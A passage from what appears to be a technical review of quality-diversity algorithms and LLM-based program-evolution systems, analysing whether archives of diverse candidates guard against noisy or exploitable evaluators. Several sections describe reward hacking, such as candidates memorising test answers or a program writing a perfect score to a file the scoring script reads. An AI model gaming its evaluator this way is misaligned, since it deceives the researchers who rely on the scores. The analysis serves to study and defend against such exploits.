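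Voronoi-Elites, which did best, has no grid and instead limits the number of candidates it keeps, to 72 here. When a new candidate exceeds that limit, the algorithm finds the two candidates with the most similar behavior and drops the lower scorer. Every 20 generations, it shrinks the archive to 20 candidates in the same way. A useful archive can evidently be quite small, since with the agent's final position as the descriptor for both methods, Voronoi-Elites solved 94.2 mazes and a MAP-Elites grid with 2,304 cells solved 86.8.

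The QD-score did not reliably predict which method would solve the mazes. Of the three MAP-Elites versions, the ones with the highest and lowest QD-scores both solved 86.8 mazes. The highest-scoring version described agents by their main directions of movement, so many elites could gather near the goal. The lowest-scoring version described agents by their final position.

### Splitting the objective instead

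Boldi, Ding and Spector's *Objectives Are All You Need* describes a method that beat MAP-Elites on deceptive problems without using a rule for keeping candidates different. One test problem was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares visited before the knight breaks a rule. The problem is deceptive because a tour that covers 63 squares may look nothing like one that covers 64.

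They split the score by region of the board. With four objectives, each counts the squares visited in one quarter. Lexicase selection then chooses each parent by putting the objectives in a new random order, keeping only the candidates that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left.

Suppose one knight visits 8, 8, 7 and 7 squares in the four quarters, and another visits 12, 2, 0 and 0. Selection on the total always picks the first knight, which has 30 squares to the second's 14. Lexicase selection picks the second knight as the parent whenever the first quarter heads the list, which happens 25% of the time, so specialists survive without any measure of diversity.

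Boldi and colleagues compared several methods, including lexicase selection and MAP-Elites, on two problems, running each method ten times with equal numbers of evaluations. On the knight's tour, lexicase selection with 16 or 64 objectives found longer tours than MAP-Elites, which used the knight's final square as its descriptor. In a deceptive maze, every method except the one with a single objective found the best possible solution, and lexicase selection found it faster than MAP-Elites. Lexicase selection also had higher QD-scores than MAP-Elites on both problems, although it never used the descriptors.

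On the deceptive version of the maze, splitting the score by time step worked about as well as splitting it by region, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from telling the search that position matters. The choice of split mattered more on a version without deception, where the aim was to reach every part of the maze using little energy. Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better on such problems.

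Both studies found that pursuing a single total score worked badly and that MAP-Elites got past the deception, but they differ over whether an explicit archive is the best remedy. Splitting the objective requires a score with parts, such as a benchmark made of many test questions, so it can't be done with a judge's single overall rating. In both studies the highest score corresponded exactly to what the researchers wanted, so neither tested what happens when finished work is scored wrongly.

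### Islands and language models

Research systems based on language models have the model write each child program instead of mutating the parent at random. The prompt contains the parent and usually some other stored programs, often called inspirations, so a stored program can influence the search without being a parent. Many of these systems also divide their candidates into subpopulations called islands.

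An island is a separate pool of candidates with its own search. A child normally stays on its parent's island, but the system occasionally copies top scorers from one island to another. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says this design is meant to avoid premature convergence, in which the candidates all become variations on one program too early.

Islands protect diversity less directly than cells do because they separate programs by ancestry rather than by features, so two islands can end up with programs based on the same idea. Copying top scorers between islands also makes the islands more alike.

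### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator. It evolves a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, scores it on one measure, and shows the model only previous solutions. It needs millions of samples from the model. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) cites FunSearch and a 1989 dissertation on genetic algorithms as the two sources for AlphaEvolve's islands.

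AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can evolve hundreds of lines of code with only thousands of samples. The user provides a starting program and an evaluation function. In each round, the system draws a parent program and some others as inspiration from its database, asks a language model for changes, runs the new program and stores it with its scores.

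Most details of how the database works are unpublished. Novikov and colleagues say its algorithm is "inspired by a combination of the MAP elites algorithm" and island models but, as *ThetaEvolve* points out, give no further details. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the database's programs diverse, but this is a second-hand account.

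*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve on a large set of mathematical problems, says that the system gives the model some of the better-scoring programs in each generation. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the manual for the commercial version, describes two ways of choosing parents. The system can select them by score or draw them from the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one measure without doing worse on another. The user sets how often the system draws from the frontier, but must set this to zero if there is only one score. With a single research-value score, the system therefore always chooses parents by score, whereas the original MAP-Elites gives every elite an equal chance.

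The manual calls AlphaEvolve "a monotonic hill-climbing algorithm" in a passage meant mainly to tell users that higher scores must mean better programs. The phrase shouldn't be read as a precise description of the database, but it would be an odd choice if the system's main purpose were to preserve variety.

Novikov and colleagues also report that optimizing several measures often improves the result on the one measure the user cares about. They suggest that programs which excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so including them in the prompt makes the model's proposals more varied. The result is close to what Boldi and colleagues found with split objectives, though the benefit here would come from the prompt examples, whereas in lexicase it comes from parent selection.

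### OpenEvolve and its descendants

OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, is better documented. According to *ThetaEvolve*, each island has its own grid, with features such as program complexity and diversity. A new program goes to a cell on its parent's island and replaces the program there only if it scores higher.

*RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves ranking algorithms for search engines, uses the same design and defines the features more exactly. Complexity is the length of the code. Diversity is the program's edit distance from the rest of the population, which is the number of small insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one program's text into another's. At regular intervals, a fixed share of the top programs on each island moves to neighboring islands, and each program can move only once.

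These features describe a program's text, while the descriptors in the maze experiments recorded behavior. Renaming every variable changes the edit distance but not the program's behavior. Two quite different methods of similar length may also end up in the same cell, where MAP-Elites discards the lower-scoring one. When the system measures edit distance against the current population, the same program can be unusual early in a run and typical later. The cell it belongs in may therefore change, whereas a robot's height and weight stay the same.

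Published accounts of OpenEvolve disagree about how it uses the grid:

- In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), which used OpenEvolve to look for one-to-one matchings between mathematical sets, the system draws the parent at random from the grid, as in original MAP-Elites.
- In *GAE*, the system draws the parent from the archive and separately adds the top-scoring elites to the prompt.
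- In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026), the grid supplies only the inspirations. A separate archive of elites supplies the parents, with an occasional random choice for exploration.

These may be different versions or settings of the same software. If the grid supplies parents, the system will sometimes work directly on a candidate like the first draft in the nine-cell example, but if the grid supplies only inspirations, that draft can help only if the language model uses something from it while improving another program.

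*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, tested what the archive contributes. It compared a regular grid, a variant called CVT (centroidal Voronoi tessellation) and a naive rule that capped the population and admitted a new program only if it beat the worst current member. In CVT, the designer chooses how many points to spread evenly over descriptor space, and each program belongs to the cell of the nearest point. The number of cells therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of features, whereas a grid with ten ranges per feature has 1,000 cells for three features and 100,000 for five.

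CVT had the best average score and needed the fewest samples. CodeEvolve surpassed AlphaEvolve's results only when it used one of the two MAP-Elites versions. This is good evidence that an archive divided into cells can raise the top score on problems such as packing shapes efficiently. It doesn't show that every system needs such an archive, and simple baselines sometimes do about as well.

### DeepEvolve's settings

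DeepEvolve has the most fully documented settings. It adds web research to the loop, so a language model reads about a problem before proposing a change. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on nine problems, including predicting molecular properties and finding cell nuclei in images.

DeepEvolve's three descriptors are performance, code length and edit distance, the last two measured relative to the other programs. It rescales each to between 0 and 1 and divides it into ten ranges, which gives 1,000 cells. Using performance as a descriptor is unusual because it puts programs with clearly different scores in different cells, where they don't compete. A child that scores much higher than its parent therefore doesn't replace it. Lehman and Stanley's maze search did badly when the score was its only descriptor,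 but DeepEvolve combines the score with two others.

The grid is also almost empty. By default, DeepEvolve keeps at most 25 programs across five islands, so they can fill no more than 2.5% of the cells. Two programs will rarely land in the same cell, so the competition between child and elite that defines MAP-Elites has little effect on selection.

DeepEvolve chooses a parent by first picking an island, then taking the best program on it with probability 0.7 and exploring with probability 0.3. If the islands are equally likely, the best program overall is the parent at least 14% of the time, compared with 4% if the system drew evenly from 25 programs. Every 25 iterations, DeepEvolve copies each island's best programs to neighboring islands, so the best program overall is chosen more often as its copies spread.

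DeepEvolve uses the grid to choose the five inspirations. The current best program is always included, whichever program the model is working on. By default, DeepEvolve also reserves a tenth of the selection for top-scoring programs. It finds the rest by shifting the parent's coordinates slightly and looking in nearby cells, so these programs resemble the parent. Exposing the model to very different ideas would mean looking in distant cells instead.

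Liu and colleagues didn't test the archive separately, but one of their comparisons shows that an archive of stepping stones can't supply ideas the language model never proposes. When they removed the web research, 100 iterations on a molecular prediction task raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The best program was a direct child of the starting program, and none of the longer lines of descent improved on it. With web research, the score reached 0.815 in the fifth generation.

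### What the systems return

The original MAP-Elites returns the whole map, while DeepEvolve returns the highest-scoring program it has produced. In the published diagram of AlphaEvolve, the output is a single "Best program". Its commercial version has a command that lists the top candidates, but it ranks them by score, so the first five could be slight variations on one idea.

Most of these systems use diversity to get around deception and reach a higher score than a greedy search would, and then report the top scorer. *RankEvolve* justifies its grid on the grounds that a search may stagnate if it always develops the best program, and the bijection study gives much the same reason. *CodeEvolve* measures success by whether it scores higher than AlphaEvolve.

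Returning only the top-scoring result is reasonable if the score is exact. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, when the best known general method had needed 49 for 56 years. Anyone can check the procedure and count the multiplications, so nobody needs the lower-scoring results. If the score is a judge's rating or a noisy benchmark, one of those results may be the better piece of work, and users can't find out if they see only the top scorer.

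## Does keeping many candidates weaken selection on the score?

An archive weakens selection on the score during the search because candidates compete only within their cells. Whether this protects the researcher from the score's errors depends on how the final result is chosen and whether those errors are the same in every cell.

### The top scorer always survives

If MAP-Elites scores each candidate once and never changes that score, the highest score in its archive is always the highest score the search has found. When a new candidate beats every earlier score, its cell is either empty or holds an elite with a lower score, so the algorithm stores it. After that, only a candidate with a still higher score can replace it.

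Variants of the algorithm keep this property. Voronoi-Elites drops the lower scorer of the two most similar candidates, so, ties aside, it never drops the top scorer. If a descriptor drifts and two programs land in the same cell, the higher scorer stays. Mouret and Clune count this as a strength, and one of their four measures of success, global performance, is the best score found anywhere in the map. Novelty search does not guarantee this, because a high scorer that resembles earlier candidates may never enter the archive.

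A researcher who runs MAP-Elites and takes the top-scoring elite has picked the highest-scoring candidate the search produced. If 100 elites are each the best of 100 candidates, the best elite is the best of 10,000. MAP-Elites can still change which candidates the search produces, because it draws parents evenly from the archive of elites, but it doesn't weaken selection on the score at the final choice.

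### How strong is the selection?

Best-of-n selection means drawing n candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measures its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of winners has moved from the distribution of ordinary candidates:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If u is the share of ordinary candidates that the winner outscores, its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a candidate drawn at random. The KL divergence is the winner's average value of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

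This gives 9.21 − 1.00 = 8.2 nats for the best of 10,000 candidates and 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.6 nats for the best of 100. An elite that beat 99 others in its cell has therefore been selected much less strongly than the overall winner.

Weaker selection can help or hurt. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. As selection on the proxy score grew stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the proxy model. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then held for values up to 60,000.

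Here d is 1.90 for the best of 100 and 2.87 for the best of 10,000. The two gold scores are equal when α/β is 4.77, the sum of the two values of d, and the best of 100 has the higher gold score only if α/β is below that. With a more reliable proxy, choosing the best of 100 instead of the best of 10,000 lowers the gold score.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the same rise and fall geometrically for reinforcement learning. The possible behaviors form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. Moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward at first, provided the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, which may lower the true reward. They derive a rule for stopping before this happens. MAP-Elites has no such rule and keeps raising the score in every cell until the budget runs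 out.

### Three cases with 10,000 candidates

The three cases below are this reference's own calculations, not published results. In each, a search has produced 10,000 candidates, 100 in each of 100 cells. Their true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cases differ only in the score's errors.

- Case A: every candidate's score has its own independent error, with a standard deviation of 1.
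- Case B: all candidates in a cell share the same error, which varies between cells with a standard deviation of 2.
- Case C: errors are as in case A, but every cell also contains an exploit with a score of 10 and a true value of 0.

"Re-evaluation" here means measuring true value exactly, which is generous, since a real second test has errors of its own.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
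| Top scorer: score | 5.4 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Top scorer: true value | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Average elite: score | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Average elite: true value | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Best of the 100 elites after re-evaluation | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Best of the 100 top scorers after re-evaluation | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Best of 100 random candidates after re-evaluation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The calculations use the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 log n), which is 4.29 for n = 10,000, and notes that no selection rule can do better on average than the best candidate in the pool. In all three cases, no method could therefore average more than about 3.85.

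### Case A: every candidate has its own error

The score is the sum of a true value and an error, each with a standard deviation of 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The top score among 10,000 candidates is about 3.85 × 1.41 = 5.4.

To get from this score to a true value, multiply by the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. *Scaling Laws* gives the general formula for a true value X and noise Z, here simplified because both average zero:

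E[X | score] = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

True value and noise each have a variance of 1, so a candidate's expected true value is half its score. For the top scorer, that is about 2.7. The average elite is the best of 100 candidates, with an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5 and an expected true value of about 1.8.

The average elite's score is inflated by 1.8, compared with 2.7 for the top scorer's. But the average elite also has a lower true value, and most researchers would prefer the better result even though its score is more misleading. With errors like these, true value always rises with the score on average, so weaker selection alone lowers the average true value of the candidates selected.

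Suppose the researcher then re-evaluates all 100 elites and keeps the best. The true values of candidates with the same score have a standard deviation of √½ = 0.71. The elites' scores also differ, which raises the standard deviation of their true values to about 0.77. The best elite should have a true value of about 1.77 + 2.51 × 0.77 = 3.70.

That is a full point better than the top scorer, but the gain comes from re-evaluating many candidates, not from the archive. If the researcher ignores cells and re-evaluates the 100 candidates with the highest scores, their true values average 1.88 with a standard deviation of 0.74, so the best should be about 1.88 + 2.51 × 0.74 = 3.74. This estimate and the one for the elites both assume that true values within each shortlist are normally distributed. A numerical calculation without that assumption gives 3.73 for the elites and 3.78 for the top scorers.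 The top scorers do slightly better because none of their places are reserved for candidates from weak cells. Re-evaluating only the ten top scorers gives about 3.5.

Much of this depends on the errors being normal. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove how the true value of the best-of-n winner changes as n grows, assuming independent errors and true values that can't exceed some maximum. With normal errors, the winner's true value keeps rising toward that maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink more slowly, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but not negligible, it eventually falls back to the average of all candidates, which is no better than picking at random.

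The winner can even be worse than a random pick if the errors are normally distributed but larger for bad candidates than for good ones. That might happen when an evaluator judges sound work consistently and strange work erratically. In one simulation where this kind of error made best-of-n selection deteriorate, the score's rank accuracy was still 0.83, so a score that usually orders candidates correctly can be unreliable among the highest-scoring ones.

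Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare on real answers scored by learned reward models. All of them occurred in code generation, and many automated research loops also select code. But the main data set had only 32 answers per question, and they warn against assuming that a curve that rises across a finite pool will keep rising in a larger one.

A larger pool is more likely to contain a rare exploit. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits the evaluator, a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one exploit, which would be the top scorer. If the pool is divided into 100 cells of 100 candidates, each cell has about a 1% chance of containing one, so on average about one of the archive's 100 elites would be an exploit. This is the best argument that archives weaken selection, but a plain list of the 100 top scorers would also contain about one exploit. In both cases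 the researcher has to look beyond the first entry and test the entries against something other than the score.

### Case B: everyone in a cell has the same error

The cases so far have treated errors as independent. An error shared by every candidate, such as a benchmark that is too easy, doesn't affect the ranking. This is one reason to score competing candidates on the same test questions. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight configurations of a language model with a budget of 64 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. When each configuration had its own eight questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points on average. When all eight shared the same 64 questions, the excess was 3.1 points. The excess fell partly because each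 configuration answered more questions, but also because sharing questions makes the errors partly cancel.

In case B, errors are shared within each cell but differ between cells. For example, if a language-model judge scored reports higher for being long, and the cells were ranges of length, all reports in a cell would get about the same bonus or penalty.

The order within each cell is then correct, because adding the same number to 100 scores doesn't change their ranking. Each elite is the best of its 100 candidates, and the elites' true values average 2.51. The best of all 10,000 candidates is also the best in its cell, so it is always in the archive. Re-evaluating all 100 elites always finds it, which gives an average true value of 3.85, the highest any method could achieve.

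The score is much less useful for comparing cells. The elites' true values have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the cell errors have one of 2, so the elites' scores have a standard deviation of about 2.05. The top score is about 2.51 standard deviations above the elites' average of 2.51, or 2.51 + 2.51 × 2.05 = 7.6. Only about 4% (0.43²/2.05²) of that 5.1-point lead comes from true value. The top scorer is therefore worth about 2.51 + 0.04 × 5.1 = 2.7, hardly more than the average of 2.51 for an elite chosen at random.

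A plain list of the 100 top scorers also does worse here. With typical cell errors, about half of the list comes from the most overrated cell and about four-fifths from the three most overrated, so the researcher spends most of the tests on a few kinds of candidate. The best of them comes out at about 3.5 in a numerical calculation. Re-evaluation still helps most, raising the result from 2.7 to 3.5, and the archive then adds almost 0.4. With only ten tests, re-evaluating ten elites drawn at random would give 3.24, because they represent the best of 1,000 candidates.

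The archive's advantage is much larger if all the candidates in a cell share an exploit. Suppose all 100 candidates in one cell have memorized the test answers and the other cells are as in case A. The 100 top scorers are then all worthless, while 99 of the 100 elites are sound and the best of them is still worth about 3.7. A search that breeds from its top scorers could easily produce such a cluster, because small variations on an exploit usually still work.

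This advantage exists only if the descriptor matches the evaluator's flaw. If the evaluator gives higher scores to confident wording but the cells are ranges of code length, each cell contains both confident and cautious reports, and the confident ones replace the cautious ones in every cell. The descriptors in systems such as OpenEvolve, mainly code length and edit distance, weren't chosen to match known flaws in evaluators.

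If a judge is known to prefer long reports, correcting the score directly is better when possible, but it requires an estimate of how large the bias is at each length. Dividing the archive by length requires only a suspicion that length matters, because scores are not compared between cells until the final choice. A researcher could reasonably choose descriptors by listing the features that an evaluator might wrongly reward and dividing the archive by them.

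### Case C: the exploit works everywhere

In case C, each cell contains one candidate that exploits the evaluator. It scores 10, far above the 5.4 that the best candidate that doesn't exploit the evaluator would reach, so it becomes the cell's elite. All 100 elites are exploits with a true value of 0, the same as an average candidate.

Re-evaluating the archived candidates reveals the problem but doesn't solve it, because none of them are good. A hundred candidates drawn at random would be a better shortlist, since the best of them would be worth about 2.5. The archive would still look healthy, with full coverage and the highest possible QD-score, 100 × 10 = 1,000.

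Such an exploit is plausible. If a scoring script reads its result from a file that the candidate can write to, a program of any length, speed or design can write a perfect score there. The descriptors distinguish programs by how they do the task, and this exploit works without doing it.

MAP-Elites also makes recovery harder here, because it discards a legitimate elite as soon as an exploit with a higher score enters the cell. With a log of all 10,000 candidates, the researcher could recognize the exploit, remove the 100 programs that use it, and re-evaluate the next 100 top scorers. The best of those would be worth about 3.8, as in case A. Storing programs takes few resources compared with producing them, so a search that uses an archive should also keep a log.

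### Real search is harsher than the model

The three cases treat the 10,000 candidates as independent draws, but a real search generates later candidates from earlier ones, so both selection pressure and exploits can build up.

A simple calculation, also this reference's own, shows how inherited error accumulates. In each generation, one parent has 100 children. Each child's true value and error differ from the parent's by independent normal amounts with a standard deviation of s, and the child with the highest score becomes the next parent. Each generation then adds an average of 2.51/1.41 = 1.77s to both the true value and the error. After ten generations and 1,000 candidates, the error has grown by 17.7s, whereas picking once from 1,000 children of the original parent would have added 3.24/1.41 = 2.3s. The true value has also grown by 17.7s, so the search has found better candidates. But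 they are far from the ones on which anyone checked the evaluator, and the assumption of steady, normal errors is least reliable there.

*Scaling Laws* reports a similar contrast: in best-of-n selection, the KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the result of the previous one, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The paper warns against using KL to compare different methods because it increases at very different rates under each. The figures of 3.6 and 8.2 nats describe single rounds of selection, so they shouldn't be applied to a full run of MAP-Elites.

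Exploits can also pass from one cell to another through offspring. Mouret and Clune use the term "goal switching" for cases where changing the elite of one cell produces a better elite for a distant one. Most elites in their neural-network experiment had parents from the same region of the map. Over many generations, though, the wandering lineages described earlier could carry code that fools the scoring script as easily as they carry useful stepping stones.

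Suppose an archive has 100 filled cells, and one contains an exploit. Each step picks a parent uniformly at random from the cells. One in ten children of an exploiting parent keeps the exploit and lands in a random cell, where it replaces any elite without the exploit. When i cells have the exploit, it takes an average of 1/(0.1 × i/100 × (1 − i/100)) steps to spread to another cell. Adding up these waits, we find that the exploit would reach half the cells in about 5,200 steps and all of them in about 10,400.

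A loop that always breeds from the top scorer would adopt the exploit on the next step. The exploit spreads much more slowly through the archive, where only two or three cells would have it on average after 1,000 steps. The delay helps if someone inspects the archive during the run and removes exploits. Without inspection, a long enough run ends in case C. Systems that favor high scorers as parents, such as DeepEvolve, would get there sooner.

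The number of attempts is also rising. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models the inflation of research results as best-of-K selection, in which researchers try K variants and report only the best. Competition gives them a reason to increase K, and AI makes each attempt easier. An archive grid that now selects the best of 100 candidates per cell will select the best of 10,000 when there are a hundred times as many attempts, unless the number of cells grows too.

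### The case for dynamic diversity

A more optimistic argument comes from biology and neuroscience. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*), Yohan John and colleagues treat Goodhart's law as one phenomenon, "proxy failure", that occurs in brains, evolution and institutions. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue in a commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, that a diverse and changing pool of agents limits the damage from proxy failure.

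Kurth-Nelson and colleagues give examples at several scales. The brain has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and each goal is a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness. The goals serve fitness better in balance than when one dominates, as in addiction. Groups of people solve problems better if members work alone for a while before combining their solutions. In a population of programs playing rock-paper-scissors, if every program plays rock, paper takes over, then scissors, and the population goes in circles without improving. A diverse population forces its members to find new strategies. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues conclude that agents need periods of separation, and that AI systems should have different objectives.

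Most of the examples involve a diversity of proxies, so they support archives and islands less than they seem to. Hunger and thirst are different goals, whereas the elites in a MAP-Elites grid are all selected on the same score. The rock-paper-scissors programs do all have the same goal, but a strategy's payoff depends on what the others play, so a strategy that exploits the population does worse as it spreads. On a fixed benchmark, a memorized answer gets the same high score however many candidates have memorized it. In their reply to the commentaries, John and his co-authors also summarize the argument in terms of proxies, warning against "a single global proxy" and recommending that the proxy be reappraised continually.

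The three cases test the premise that variety among candidates is enough when the score stays the same. Variety makes almost no difference in case A, helps in case B, and fails in case C. It helps in case B because the errors differ between cells, so the archive behaves a little like a set of 100 proxies, each used only to compare similar candidates. The cases don't test the commentary's own premise, that the proxies differ and change. The commentary's examples make that premise plausible, but they come from a short review and include no test of a research system.

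A variation on case A suggests how much using different proxies could help. If four evaluators with independent errors score every candidate and the researcher averages their scores, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.5. The top scorer's true value rises from 2.7 to 3.85/√1.25 = 3.4, without any archive or re-evaluation. This takes four times as many evaluations. Re-evaluating the top ten candidates achieved about the same result with only ten additional tests, but those tests had to measure true value exactly.

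The evaluators must also make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that comparing evaluators' scores can't reveal an error they all share. If a candidate's true quality were lower by some amount and every evaluator overrated it by that amount, the observed scores would be unchanged. Four language-model judges with similar training might all give a high score to the same empty but well-written proposal, and their agreement would look like good evidence for it.

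## What fills an archive when the score is noisy or can be cheated?

MAP-Elites scores each candidate once and never checks the result. If scores vary between runs, the archive gradually fills with candidates that were lucky. If candidates can cheat the evaluator, the archive can fill with exploits. The worked cases in the previous section derived both effects from assumed errors, so they don't show how serious either is in practice. Experiments with simulated robots have measured the effect of luck well. The evidence on exploits consists of a few well-documented failures and many anecdotes.

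### Why lucky candidates stay

Only a higher score can displace an elite, so the elite's recorded score is the highest single result that any candidate in the cell has had. The search keeps making slightly changed copies of its elites, which gives each cell many chances at a lucky result.

Suppose a program would average 70 over many runs, with single runs varying around that average by a standard deviation of 5. If the search makes 100 equally good variants, their highest score will be about 70 + 2.51 × 5 = 82.5. A better program, with an average of 78, then has to beat 82.5 on its only test, and has about an 18% chance of doing so. After 1,000 variants, the score to beat is about 86 and the chance is 5%. The longer the search runs, the less likely an improvement of this size is to enter the archive.

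Noise can also put a candidate in the wrong cell. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) study problems in which both the score and the descriptor vary between tests. A candidate that usually belongs in a crowded cell may land once in a cell that is hard to reach, and stay there because no other candidate arrives to compete with it. They cite earlier work showing that MAP-Elites favors candidates with highly variable descriptors, because they scatter over several cells and survive in some of them. A program's code length is the same in every test, but its running time depends partly on how busy the machine is, so an archive sorted by running time could have this problem.

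### Corrected archives

To find out how much of an archive is due to luck, researchers rerun every elite many times and take its average or median score and descriptor. They then use these values to place the elites in an empty grid under the usual rules, producing a corrected archive. Some elites score lower than recorded. Others move to a different cell, where they may lose to a better candidate, so coverage can fall along with the QD-score.

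Flageat and Cully used 512 reruns per cell and took the median, whereas earlier studies used 50 reruns. They tested several algorithms on four simulated tasks: a robot arm, a six-legged robot, a two-legged Walker and a more difficult robot called Ant. For the arm and the six-legged robot, they added the same amount of random noise to every candidate's results. For the Walker and Ant, they varied the starting position, which affects some controllers more than others. They ran each algorithm ten times at each budget, from 256 to 16,384 evaluations per generation.

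MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its QD-score after correction than any method designed for noise. The comparison also included random search as a control, which generated random controllers in every generation instead of modifying elites, but stored them by the same rule. On the Walker, random search ended with a significantly better corrected archive than MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing similar controllers until one scores well by luck, while random search keeps trying unrelated ones.

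They report this reversal only for the Walker. The reversal shows that an uncorrected QD-score isn't enough to determine which of two searches did better, but not that MAP-Elites is generally worse than random search under noise. Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call archives full of misjudged candidates "illusory".

The 512 reruns don't count toward an algorithm's budget, because they only measure how well it did. A fast simulator makes this practical. A research group whose tests each take hours of computing couldn't do it, but it could rerun each elite a few times and measure the average drop in score.

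### Testing again during the search

The simplest remedy is to test every new candidate a fixed number of times and use the average. This reduces how many candidates can be tried, since 1,024 evaluations cover 1,024 new candidates at one test each but only 128 at eight tests each. Averaging did worse than plain MAP-Elites at the smallest budget, and it was no better overall on the six-legged robot and Ant. It is fairer to finished candidates, but Flageat and Cully suspect that it eliminates candidates that are still unreliable but could lead to something good. For example, a robot that has only begun to learn to walk will fall over in most tests, so it may be removed from the archive before it can improve.

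Adaptive sampling allocates tests more selectively. A new candidate must get through as many tests as the elite in its cell has already had, and the algorithm drops it early if it does poorly. Whenever a candidate challenges an elite, the algorithm also tests the elite again. It moves the elite if the results show that it belongs in another cell, and removes it if it keeps landing outside its cell. Each cell stores a few spare candidates to replace an elite that leaves. This method uses few evaluations, but it must run them one after another because each result determines what to test next. It is therefore extremely slow on hardware that can run thousands of simulations at once.

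A deep grid avoids repeated tests. It stores several candidates per cell, and a new candidate can replace any of them, regardless of score. The algorithm picks a cell at random and then a parent within it, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. A candidate with one lucky score therefore can't hold a cell indefinitely, and candidates that perform reliably gradually fill the cell with similar offspring. However, the grid can lose its best candidate at any time. The deep grid gave the best results on three of the four tasks but did poorly on Ant, whose controllers had the most parameters to search.

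The two best methods on Ant were ones Flageat and Cully had designed themselves. The simpler one tests each new candidate once, then retests the whole archive in every generation and keeps a running average for each candidate. A candidate that scores well by luck enters the archive but soon loses its place. The other method also tests new candidates more times as the archive's scores become more certain, which produced slightly better archives but took longer. Both methods need enough evaluations in each generation to retest the whole archive.

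They conclude that admitting varied candidates first and questioning them later is more promising than demanding reliability at the start. This seems like good advice for research systems that use language models, partly because their archives are often small. DeepEvolve keeps at most 25 programs, so retesting all of them once every 25 iterations would only double the number of evaluations.

Another option is to repair the archive after the search. ARIA, a method from Grillotti and colleagues, tests many slightly altered versions of each elite, then shifts the elite toward the versions that stayed in the right cell and scored well. Afterward it fills empty cells by starting from elites in neighboring ones. Grillotti and colleagues report that it improves the quality and coverage of any given archive by at least 50%. But ARIA works by adding small random numbers to a controller's parameters,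 and there is no obvious equivalent for a program's text.

### Selecting agent designs on a noisy test

Luck causes the same problem for coding agents. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied automated searches for scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through a series of calls to a language model, for example to draft an answer, critique it and then revise it. The searches selected scaffolds by their accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the final test used the 2025 problems. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answered both sets of problems.

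They compared three searches. Two of them, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, are evolutionary systems that show the language model earlier programs, chosen for a mix of score and variety. The third, a simple baseline, asked a model for 50 working scaffolds independently and kept the best. The reference was hand-written majority voting, which asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer.

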